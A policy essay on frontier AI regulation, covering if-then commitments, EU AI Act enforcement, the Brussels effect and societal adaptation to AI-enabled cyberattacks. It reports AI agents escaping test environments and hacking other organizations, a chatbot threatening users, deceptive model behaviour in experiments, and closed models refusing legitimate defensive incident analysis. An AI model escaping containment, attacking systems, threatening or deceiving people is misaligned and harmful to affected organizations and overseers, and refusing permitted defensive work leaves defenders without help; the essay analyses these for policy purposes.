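The people most reluctant to regulate early worry about the second kind of rule. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer favors "permissionless innovation", which Winter and Bullock summarize as enforcing existing laws, encouraging voluntary standards and otherwise leaving developers free to build.

The case for building government capacity first is stronger than its critics often allow. AI companies are already subject to criminal law, contract law and the law on compensation for injuries, so the absence of an AI statute doesn't leave them free to defraud or injure people. Casper and colleagues quote the venture capitalist Martin Casado, who argues that governments should depart from the existing rules only once they understand how much risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Casado has an obvious interest in that conclusion because he invests in technology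 companies, but it is fair to ask how much risk AI adds.

The harms of overregulation are also easy to overlook. Winter and Bullock concede that barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Nobody can identify those victims, so nobody lobbies for them, whereas the victims of a nuclear accident would be on the news. A legislature under pressure to do something about AI could make the same mistake. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) challenges the idea that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. Legislators are most likely to misjudge a technology when it is changing rapidly. The American government largely left the early internet alone, and Winter and Bullock agree that this worked out better than the law on home taping.

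Even a government that only collects information may not stay neutral. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites earlier research on "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they submit. An agency that gets most of its facts from five or ten developers could come to see the problem as they do. It may also look for reasons to use its staff and budget.

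Winter and Bullock reply that nuclear technology produced weapons as well as power plants, and nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. They think enthusiasm for permissionless innovation usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become that powerful. That is, Thierer is probably right about most proposed rules if AI remains comparable to other software. But if it becomes comparable to a weapon, compensating victims afterwards is a poor remedy, because they may be unable to trace the harm to a company's decision, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

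Permissionless innovation gives officials no reliable way to find out which of these situations they are in, so it is a much more persuasive argument against detailed rules on how people use AI than against requiring a few very rich companies to report test results. Its defenders can answer that reporting duties tend to grow into heavier ones. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but point out that officials would then be acting on what they had learned from the reports.

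### If-then commitments

A government that wants to hold off on strict rules can still decide in advance when they should start. In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not. Companies began adopting these commitments voluntarily in 2023, and Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators use the same form.

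Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The danger is a model that can replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the "tripwire" if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

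No one can run that experiment for real, but testers could give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that are hard in the same ways, let only some of the volunteers use the model, and compare the results. This is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. These tests are better at clearing a model than at showing that it is dangerous, because a model that does badly is probably far from the line, while one that does well may still be unable to guide a novice through months of practical work. To allow for error, the commitment can require the safeguards to start when a model seems to be getting close to the line.

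The developer's own staff would do the measuring at first. Karnofsky hoped that outside auditors would then check their work and that regulators would eventually enforce the commitments that had proved practical. Once a model reaches the line, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the weights securely enough that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. Both conditions apply immediately, so a developer that can't meet them should not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. Publishing the weights would break the commitment.

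If a law contained such a rule, officials would have drafted the safeguards before the dangerous model existed. They would then only have to detect the capability and enforce the safeguards, which might be possible within a period like the 42 days of Mythos's internal use. The rule also suits people who disagree about how soon the danger will come, because the safeguards would apply as soon as the capability appeared, and until then the rule would require little spending beyond testing. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve this treatment.

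Experience with the voluntary version is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many built around such thresholds. Several developers used the buffer as intended that year, adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold or soon would.

The commitments have been less firm on timing. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not introduce the required safeguards immediately. The policy reached its ninth version in July 2026, less than three years after the first. Frequent revision makes sense when the science is this young, but a company that can rewrite its own commitment is not firmly bound by it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judges that the February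 2026 rewrite improved transparency but still relies largely on self-reporting, and raises the worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### If the warning comes too late

A trigger is useful only if someone notices that a model has reached it. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company had also promised a specific safety buffer, but in one area it had not designed its tests to measure that buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead. In February 2026 it said it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

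People can also carry on even when they see that a trigger has been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers a commitment someone might have written in 2020 to pause if AI showed apparently deceptive or misaligned behavior. Models have since shown such behavior in experiments, and developers have not paused. It is easy to choose, in hindsight, a hypothetical commitment that others would have broken, and "apparently deceptive" is too vague to be a good trigger. But the example shows why triggers need to be precise and why the developer should not be the only judge of whether a model has met one.

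One remedy is to apply the safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is safely below the threshold. Fewer dangerous models would go without safeguards, but more harmless ones would face burdensome restrictions. As tests become less conclusive, the rule would also grow closer to the precautionary approach that Winter and Bullock reject. They would have to accept some precaution, because a trigger that requires proof of danger will often come too late.

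The institutions may not be ready in time either. If Christiano's three-year warning is right, a testing body that takes years to build could still be half finished when governments need it. That is a serious objection to putting off all binding rules until the body is ready, but a weaker one to starting to build it now, because a law passed tomorrow would need many of the same experts to enforce it.

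### Who has the evidence, and who can act on it

Developers know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how their unreleased models perform. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the work. Companies also have reasons not to document problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help a plaintiff in court. They also note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023.

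Better-trained officials still need laws that require companies to keep records and disclose them, because voluntary requests won't fix this. They also need protected whistleblowers and auditors who can see the original records. Regulating on evidence therefore has to start with some binding rules. Its supporters largely agree on those rules with people who want rules in the developer jurisdictions, but the two groups disagree about whether governments should also adopt licensing or strict safety requirements before the evidence is in.

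A well-informed government may still be unable to act. Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would help officials discover a danger but would not let them stop a release. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers, pointing to a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War was punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. But a government might need to take some of the same actions in a real emergency.

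This is a good reason to limit emergency powers, but without them, officials in a crisis are more likely to use whatever law is available than to do nothing. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An if-then rule could give officials a narrower power. The law would name the capability that triggers the power and the body that tests for it, any order would expire after a short period unless officials renewed it, and the company could challenge the order in court. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act already includes a time limit and court review, but it depends on an official's judgment rather than a test known in advance.

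## The case for regulating foreign developers through market access

A government that hosts no frontier developer still controls its own market. It can require any company that sells a model there to test the model, report the results and reduce the dangers it finds. Because this duty is a condition of sale, it applies wherever the company is based.

Supporters hope to do more than protect their own residents. If there is a Brussels effect, one large market's rules will shape the model that the whole world uses.

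### What the EU asks of a foreign developer

The EU AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far. It covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one with no office in Europe. Every provider must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on its model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

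Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, although a provider whose model passes the compute threshold can try to show that the model is an exception. The duties begin before release, because the provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing such a model. This gives European officials part of the warning that would otherwise reach only the developer's home government. The provider must then evaluate the model, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

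The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, explains how to do this in more detail than the Act does. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risks, tests each covered model before release and sends the AI Office a Model Report. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before going any further. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists some ways to do this, including filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages. Signatories must also protect unreleased weights against hackers and their own employees.

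Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But its legal weight is limited. Schwab and colleagues point out that a company may rely on the Code as evidence of compliance, whereas only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The most detailed rules therefore bind only the companies that agreed to them, while companies that refuse to sign must still satisfy the Act's much vaguer text.

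### What the Commission can do about a violation

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal or recall. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the independent evaluations the office commissions can include access to source code. It ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

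Before its enforcement powers began in August, the EU depended on developers' goodwill. After the Mythos announcement, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson could only promise to secure access to Mythos, if needed, once the enforcement powers began. Anthropic did offer the cybersecurity agency access before August, and OpenAI offered access to a new model of its own, though neither company had to.

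The Commission's first formal step was to send information requests to more than 30 providers, as Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use its stronger powers only if the discussions fail. This is sensible for companies that cooperate, but it also reflects the AI Office's small staff. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, not many more than the number of providers that received requests. The office also gets help from a 60-member expert panel and from outside contractors, including METR, which advises on how to assess loss of control. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, expected the Code's success to depend on institutional capacity and the political will to enforce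 it.

### When one market's rules spread to others

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect and described the conditions for it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted them to AI. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules into their own law. A de facto effect is more likely under five conditions:

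- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve it.
- EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respect.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and enforce them.
- Demand is inelastic, meaning that customers keep buying even if the rules make the product somewhat dearer or worse.
- Separate versions for Europe and for everywhere else are expensive to make.

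The logic comes down to a comparison of costs. Let *V* be the profit a developer expects from the EU before the cost of compliance, *L* the cost of making a compliant version for the EU alone, and *G* the cost of applying EU rules everywhere, including any sales lost elsewhere. If the EU reliably enforces its rules, a de facto effect occurs when

*G* < *L* and *G* < *V*.

If making a separate European version costs a company less than changing its product worldwide, and less than the European market is worth to it, the company will make that version and nobody outside Europe will benefit. If both options cost more than the market is worth, the company will leave. A large market is worth more to the company. Inelastic demand protects that value and also keeps down the cost of changing the product worldwide, because customers in other countries will tolerate the changes. Stricter rules make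 both options more expensive, so the EU can't simply keep adding requirements and expect them to spread.

The EU meets the condition on market size fairly well, with 450 million consumers. European rules are stricter than American ones, although California's SB 53 has narrowed the gap on published frameworks and incident reports. The AI Office's capacity is doubtful. Demand is probably inelastic for businesses that have built products on a particular model, but a customer who can switch to a nearly equivalent model in an afternoon has little reason to accept a worse one.

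Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about a de facto effect for some products the Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices and certain systems for managing workers. Nobody can check that forecast yet, because the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Siegmann and Anderljung were more tentative about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They suggested that developers might follow EU rules everywhere so that those products would comply by default.

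### Can a developer comply in Europe alone?

For frontier models, most of the disagreement is about the cost of a separate European version. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI differs from the best-known case of the Brussels effect, the EU's data protection law (GDPR). To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collected and stored personal data, and then had no reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, which costs little compared with training a model. European customers and officials get the full risk assessment, and everyone else gets whatever their own law requires.

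Schwab and colleagues also report the opposing argument, that the Code's safety measures act on the model itself. A developer would need a different model for each market to avoid applying those measures abroad, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it. Siegmann and Anderljung call this problem "early forking". If a rule affects a choice made early in development, the company has to maintain two products from that point on.

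Each argument is right about some of the measures:

| Measure | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Only by training a second model |
| Protecting unreleased weights from theft | No, because a thief can take them from the least secure copy |
| Testing a model before release | Hardly, since the findings are about the same model everywhere |
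| Delaying release or blocking certain answers | Yes, according to where the customer is |
| Sending Model Reports and incident reports to officials | Yes |

Measures that change or protect a model's weights are likely to extend to other countries, unlike those that let outsiders check the company's work. European rules may make a model safer for a person in Brazil without the Brazilian government ever seeing the evidence.

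A requirement to filter training data can affect a model only if the developer knows about it before training. The law firm Slaughter and May found that many of the issues most important to providers were still unclear after enforcement had begun. A company that can't tell what the EU requires during training will probably do its compliance work afterward, when it can change little besides the paperwork.

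It is also hard to show that the EU caused companies' behavior. Several developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so a signatory that tests its models worldwide may only be doing what it already did. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) warns against treating mentions of the Act in company policies as success, because influence is not the same as impact. It would be much better evidence if a developer changed its training to satisfy the Code and then sold the changed model everywhere.

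### What other user jurisdictions have done

The de jure effect is easier to measure. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They recorded provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, were binding law in force. The EU had 26 of those and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had none of their own.

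The pattern is clearest in evaluation. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are in binding law. Only the EU clearly requires developers to evaluate their models, although Schwab and colleagues also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as applying to the company that built the model. Korea is at most a partial exception. Its high-performance category covers only models at or above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, that are also state of the art and meet a severity test. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

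Outside Korea, governments that copied the EU's AI Act have mostly borrowed its category of high-risk uses rather than its category of general-purpose models. Chile's government drafted a bill close to the EU law, but it has been before the legislature since 2024, and experts there expected it to go no further in that form. Comparable bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria haven't passed either.

The EU was bound to score well in these counts because Schwab and colleagues built their four areas partly from the EU Act. They also recorded what the texts require rather than what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also uses its position as a customer. Under a 2026 guideline, suppliers of generative AI to the government are to verify a system before release and again after a major update. This sets a condition of sale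 without a statute, but only for what the government buys.

Few countries could copy the EU's approach alone. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that almost any state can regulate the local businesses that use a model, but only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules on developers abroad. They advise the rest to form coalitions in the international bodies that set technical standards, where each country's standards organization usually has one vote.

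*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes an easier kind of cooperation, in which every evaluation report would state which version of the model was tested, how much access the testers had, what methods they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether an evaluation written for Brussels was good enough, without ordering another. Countries wouldn't have to agree on how safe a model must be. Developers could still prepare different paperwork for each country, but sending them all the European report would become the easiest option.

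### Relying on other regulators in a British bill

Britain has good evaluators but a much smaller market than the EU. In December 2024, when its government was preparing a bill on frontier AI, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield et al., 2024) reported on a meeting of experts at Oxford. The paper recommended that the law cover companies anywhere in the world whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency.

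The proposal would spare developers duplicate tests and let British officials focus on cases where another regulator had failed. Caputo and colleagues also hoped for a "London Effect", in which a well-designed British law would influence conduct abroad. They suggested offering free evaluations and safety certificates to attract developers of open-weight models.

The difficulty is finding a regulator to rely on. American state laws don't certify that a model is safe, and China's security assessments focus on other risks. That leaves mainly the EU, whose AI Office has powers but few staff, and Britain's own AI Security Institute, which still had no statutory mandate at the end of July 2026. Schwab and colleagues found no British law that imposed a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The Oxford design makes sense for a medium-sized country only if a larger one does the regulating.

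### Leicht's case against outside influence

The policy analyst Anton Leicht opposes this approach, arguing in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) that attempts to influence American AI development from abroad are failing and have become counterproductive. He sees little practical relevance in the legal argument that the EU regulates only entry to its market, because companies can't feasibly make wholly separate European products, so a condition of sale changes how they develop their models. He therefore accepts much of the reasoning behind the Brussels effect, and calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective way to implement the Act.

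Leicht doubts that the EU can enforce such rules. As soon as a rule becomes a real burden, a developer can ask the American government for help and use its own economic weight against the EU. Besides complying or leaving, it can then stay in the market and ignore the rule. Leicht thinks laws of this kind work best when few politicians are paying attention. Officials settle the details quietly, companies build compliance departments, and by the time anyone objects the rules are hard to remove. The GDPR may have benefited from this, but AI is now too prominent, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies. Leicht also wonders whether the EU's transparency rules add enough to SB 53 to justify the effort.

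Leicht argues that the strategy does harm. He says that safety advocates in the United States now have to defend themselves against the accusation of importing European regulation, and that advocates in Europe and elsewhere lose credibility when they ask their governments to use scarce leverage for the benefit of the world rather than their own country. He would have advocates outside the United States help their countries prepare for AI instead.

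Schwab and colleagues answer that most user jurisdictions have already made that change. Outside the EU and Korea, almost none of the rules they have enacted apply to developers before a model's release. Most cover how governments, banks and online platforms use AI. Leicht's criticism therefore applies mainly to the EU, which also has the best chance of proving him wrong. Christoph replies instead that the EU's market influences developers through cheap, reusable compliance rather than prominent prohibitions. A rule that costs a developer little gives it no reason to appeal to Washington, but this doesn't help if making a model safe turns out to be expensive.

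The evidence of political harm is thin. Leicht describes a reputation without measuring it, and Illinois passed the strictest of the three American state laws after he wrote. He also objects partly to the publicity, and would have preferred advocates to let a "gentle Brussels effect" spread quietly. The conflict with national interest is smaller than he suggests when the dangers reach Europe. OpenAI's agents took over a German website in spring 2026, and the company sent the Commission an incident report about it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

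### An investigation of tests run abroad

Leicht's prediction about enforcement may soon be tested. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that both companies had briefed the Commission before going public. This is some evidence that the reporting channels work, at least when an incident is about to become public anyway.

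The Commission later sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

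The Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover a model under test at all. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a narrower reading of the exemption from a Commission official. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. According to the official, this happened with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The official's reading has a weakness as a safety rule, because the law would apply to a model under test only after containment had failed.

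Article 55 of the Act supports a broader argument. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing them as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, the violation would be the company's failure to foresee and prevent an escape, even if every test took place in California. The EU would then have some authority over internal use, where user jurisdictions have had the least.

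Even with that authority, the Commission would have little leverage over a developer that sells nothing in Europe. It could take a model off the European market, but it could not stop an experiment in San Francisco. The companies might also object that the hacks happened before August 2, when the Commission gained its power to fine, although the underlying duties already applied.

A formal investigation would also provoke Washington, since President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. If the Commission drops the matter under American pressure, Leicht will have been right about the politics, whatever the Act says. But if the Commission makes the companies contain their tests better, people outside the EU will benefit too, because an agent that can't get out of a test environment can't attack people in any country.

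## The case for preparing every country for models that will spread

An EU investigation can make one company contain its tests better, but it can't stop another company from publishing a model with the same abilities. People who want to prepare every country for such models think governments can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it. They value the delay mainly as time to strengthen defenses. Every government needs to do this, because an attacker with a downloaded model can target a hospital in any country.

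### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner bases the argument on how the cost of AI changes. Training the most advanced models takes more and more computing power, so only a few companies can do it and governments can keep track of them. But once a model has a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, the cost of reproducing that ability falls quickly. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

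*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of how models spread. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

Toner concludes that a permanent ban on models that could help terrorists would have to cover more people each year and would work less and less well. She compares it to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and they were enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is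 scarce.

Toner would instead use the gap between the best models and the widely available ones, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee what a capability will let attackers do and ends when the capability is widely available. If *s* is now the date of that forecast, the buffer lasts *D* + (*r* − *s*), the same period a government has to respond. But adaptation has no single finishing date. A law against releasing a model is useless if it takes effect a week after the weights are public, whereas a campaign that has secured 60% of hospitals by then has protected those hospitals.

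Governments can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting the capability earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Toner supports both, so her disagreement with people who want rules for developers is smaller than her title suggests. She accepts restrictions that lengthen the buffer by a year or two, but opposes a policy that depends on keeping them forever.

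### Avoidance, defense and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use the time. They divide the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Rules for developers act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the last three. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defense makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterward.

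The cyberattack measures below come from Bernardi and colleagues. The disease measures are Toner's, sorted into the same categories.

| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International cooperation to find and prosecute attackers | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defense | Finding and patching flaws with AI; sharing warnings | Stockpiles of protective equipment; vaccines against many pathogens |
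| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid | Spotting outbreaks early; producing treatments quickly |

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. The last step is often the slow one. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, but an adaptation buffer for AI may last only months. The framework is useful for listing options, but it can't show whether anyone will carry them out in time. Claude Mythos Preview was a large practical test of this.

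### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April, which it called Project Glasswing, gave defenders a buffer that no law required.

By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with a weaker Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can reuse and volunteers often maintain. One flaw, in a security library called wolfSSL that runs on billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine.

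Most of the flaws Mythos found were real, but it often overrated their severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws it had reported in open-source software and rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical.

Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the data and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

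Anthropic now publishes details of each flaw once its disclosure period ends, so outsiders can check some of the work. But the backlog remains. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 open-source flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Some reports may be false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But even if there were twice as many patches as Anthropic knew of, about three quarters of the reports would still lack one.

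By convention, someone who finds a software flaw keeps it secret for 90 days so that the maintainer can fix it. GLM-5.2 followed Mythos after 70 days, so defenders had less time than the convention allows. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. If GLM-5.2 did match Mythos at finding bugs, the first comparable model arrived two weeks after that prediction.

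A large company can fix security flaws faster than volunteers can, and it can get help that few volunteer projects could count on. Financial Express' *Oracle Java faces cyber attack risk* reports that in November Oracle patched serious flaws in Java, one of the most widely used programming languages. A startup had found them with an OpenAI model and told Oracle only the month before. The startup also worked with the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and American and Singaporean officials issued public warnings.

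### From the patch to the hospital

A patch offers no protection until it is installed. An annual study of security breaches, covered in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), found that the median time to fully patch a flaw had risen from 32 days to 43. Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38% a year earlier. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug hunting.

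Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos finds. Adding a median of 43 days for installation gives 57 days, which would have left 13 of the 70 days to find, confirm and report the flaw. This estimate is rough because it adds an average to a median from a different set of flaws, but it suggests that a typical organization would barely have installed the patch in time and a slow one would have been too late.

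Hospitals are often slow to update their devices, for good reasons. For *Patching Up*, Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organizations and three device manufacturers, and collected data on how 25 medical devices received updates. The researchers found updating so laborious and costly that they doubted whether conventional patching could work in healthcare at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks* describes a survey of 551 healthcare professionals by the security company RunSafe. In it, 44% said their organizations used devices with known, unpatched flaws, and 28% said they used devices that no longer received support. RunSafe sells protection against cyberattacks on medical devices, but the interviews in *Patching Up* are consistent with its findings.

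Hospitals also can't copy the strict controls that banks use. In Help Net Security's *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (2026), Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium explains that ward computers may stay logged in for a whole shift, because a clinician must never lose access to a patient's record in an emergency. Staff work around any control that gets in the way. Better-designed networks and detailed activity logs can help even when a patch never arrives. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, the security officer of Corewell Health, a Michigan hospital system, says Corewell assumes attackers will get these capabilities and plans to withstand and recover from attacks as well as prevent them.

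Very short buffers are of little use to places such as hospitals. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company could test its safeguards in that time, but a hospital could hardly replace an infusion pump. To use the next buffer well, governments should probably spend less on finding flaws, which AI now does cheaply, and more on helping maintainers write patches and helping hospitals install them or replace old equipment.

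### Do open-weight models help defenders?

Some defenders think the spread of models can help them respond to attacks. When Hugging Face discovered in July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, it first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but their guardrails blocked the work because it involved malicious code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The attacker turned out to be an OpenAI system under test. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Delangue's business depends on open-weight models, but it did need one to analyze this attack.

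Attackers benefit from the same freedom. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the same benchmark. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers Delangue's argument overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A gang can also run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where no provider records what it does. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that closed models discouraged attackers because the provider recorded everything they did.

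Closed models could give defenders much of the same help if developers removed the guardrails for vetted users. Anthropic runs such a program. However, Hugging Face needed help in the middle of an attack, and users in other countries may lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as the American export order in June showed. Hospitals and governments therefore have good reason to keep a capable open-weight model in reserve. These access problems are a weaker reason to publish every stronger model immediately, because a reserve model only has to be good enough for the defender's work, while each new capability may reach attackers before anyone has prepared for it.

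### What countries without a frontier developer can do

Leicht recommends that safety advocates work on national preparation, starting with resilience to misuse. He expects criminals to target rich countries whose governments have largely ignored AI. He thinks those governments can't regulate the models, so a clear warning would leave them little choice but to pay for defenses. He would connect this spending to the rearmament under way in Europe and parts of East Asia, where governments already want to depend less on Washington.

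His program also covers economic security. If AI moves income from a country's workers to American companies, the country's government will struggle to tax that income and pay it back to the workers. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that countries outside the two leaders can still compete, and even lead, at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Defense and adaptation require access to good models, which a foreign company may not provide. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small country's health records system would have trouble meeting that standard, though the country would benefit if its hospitals used software that a partner had fixed.

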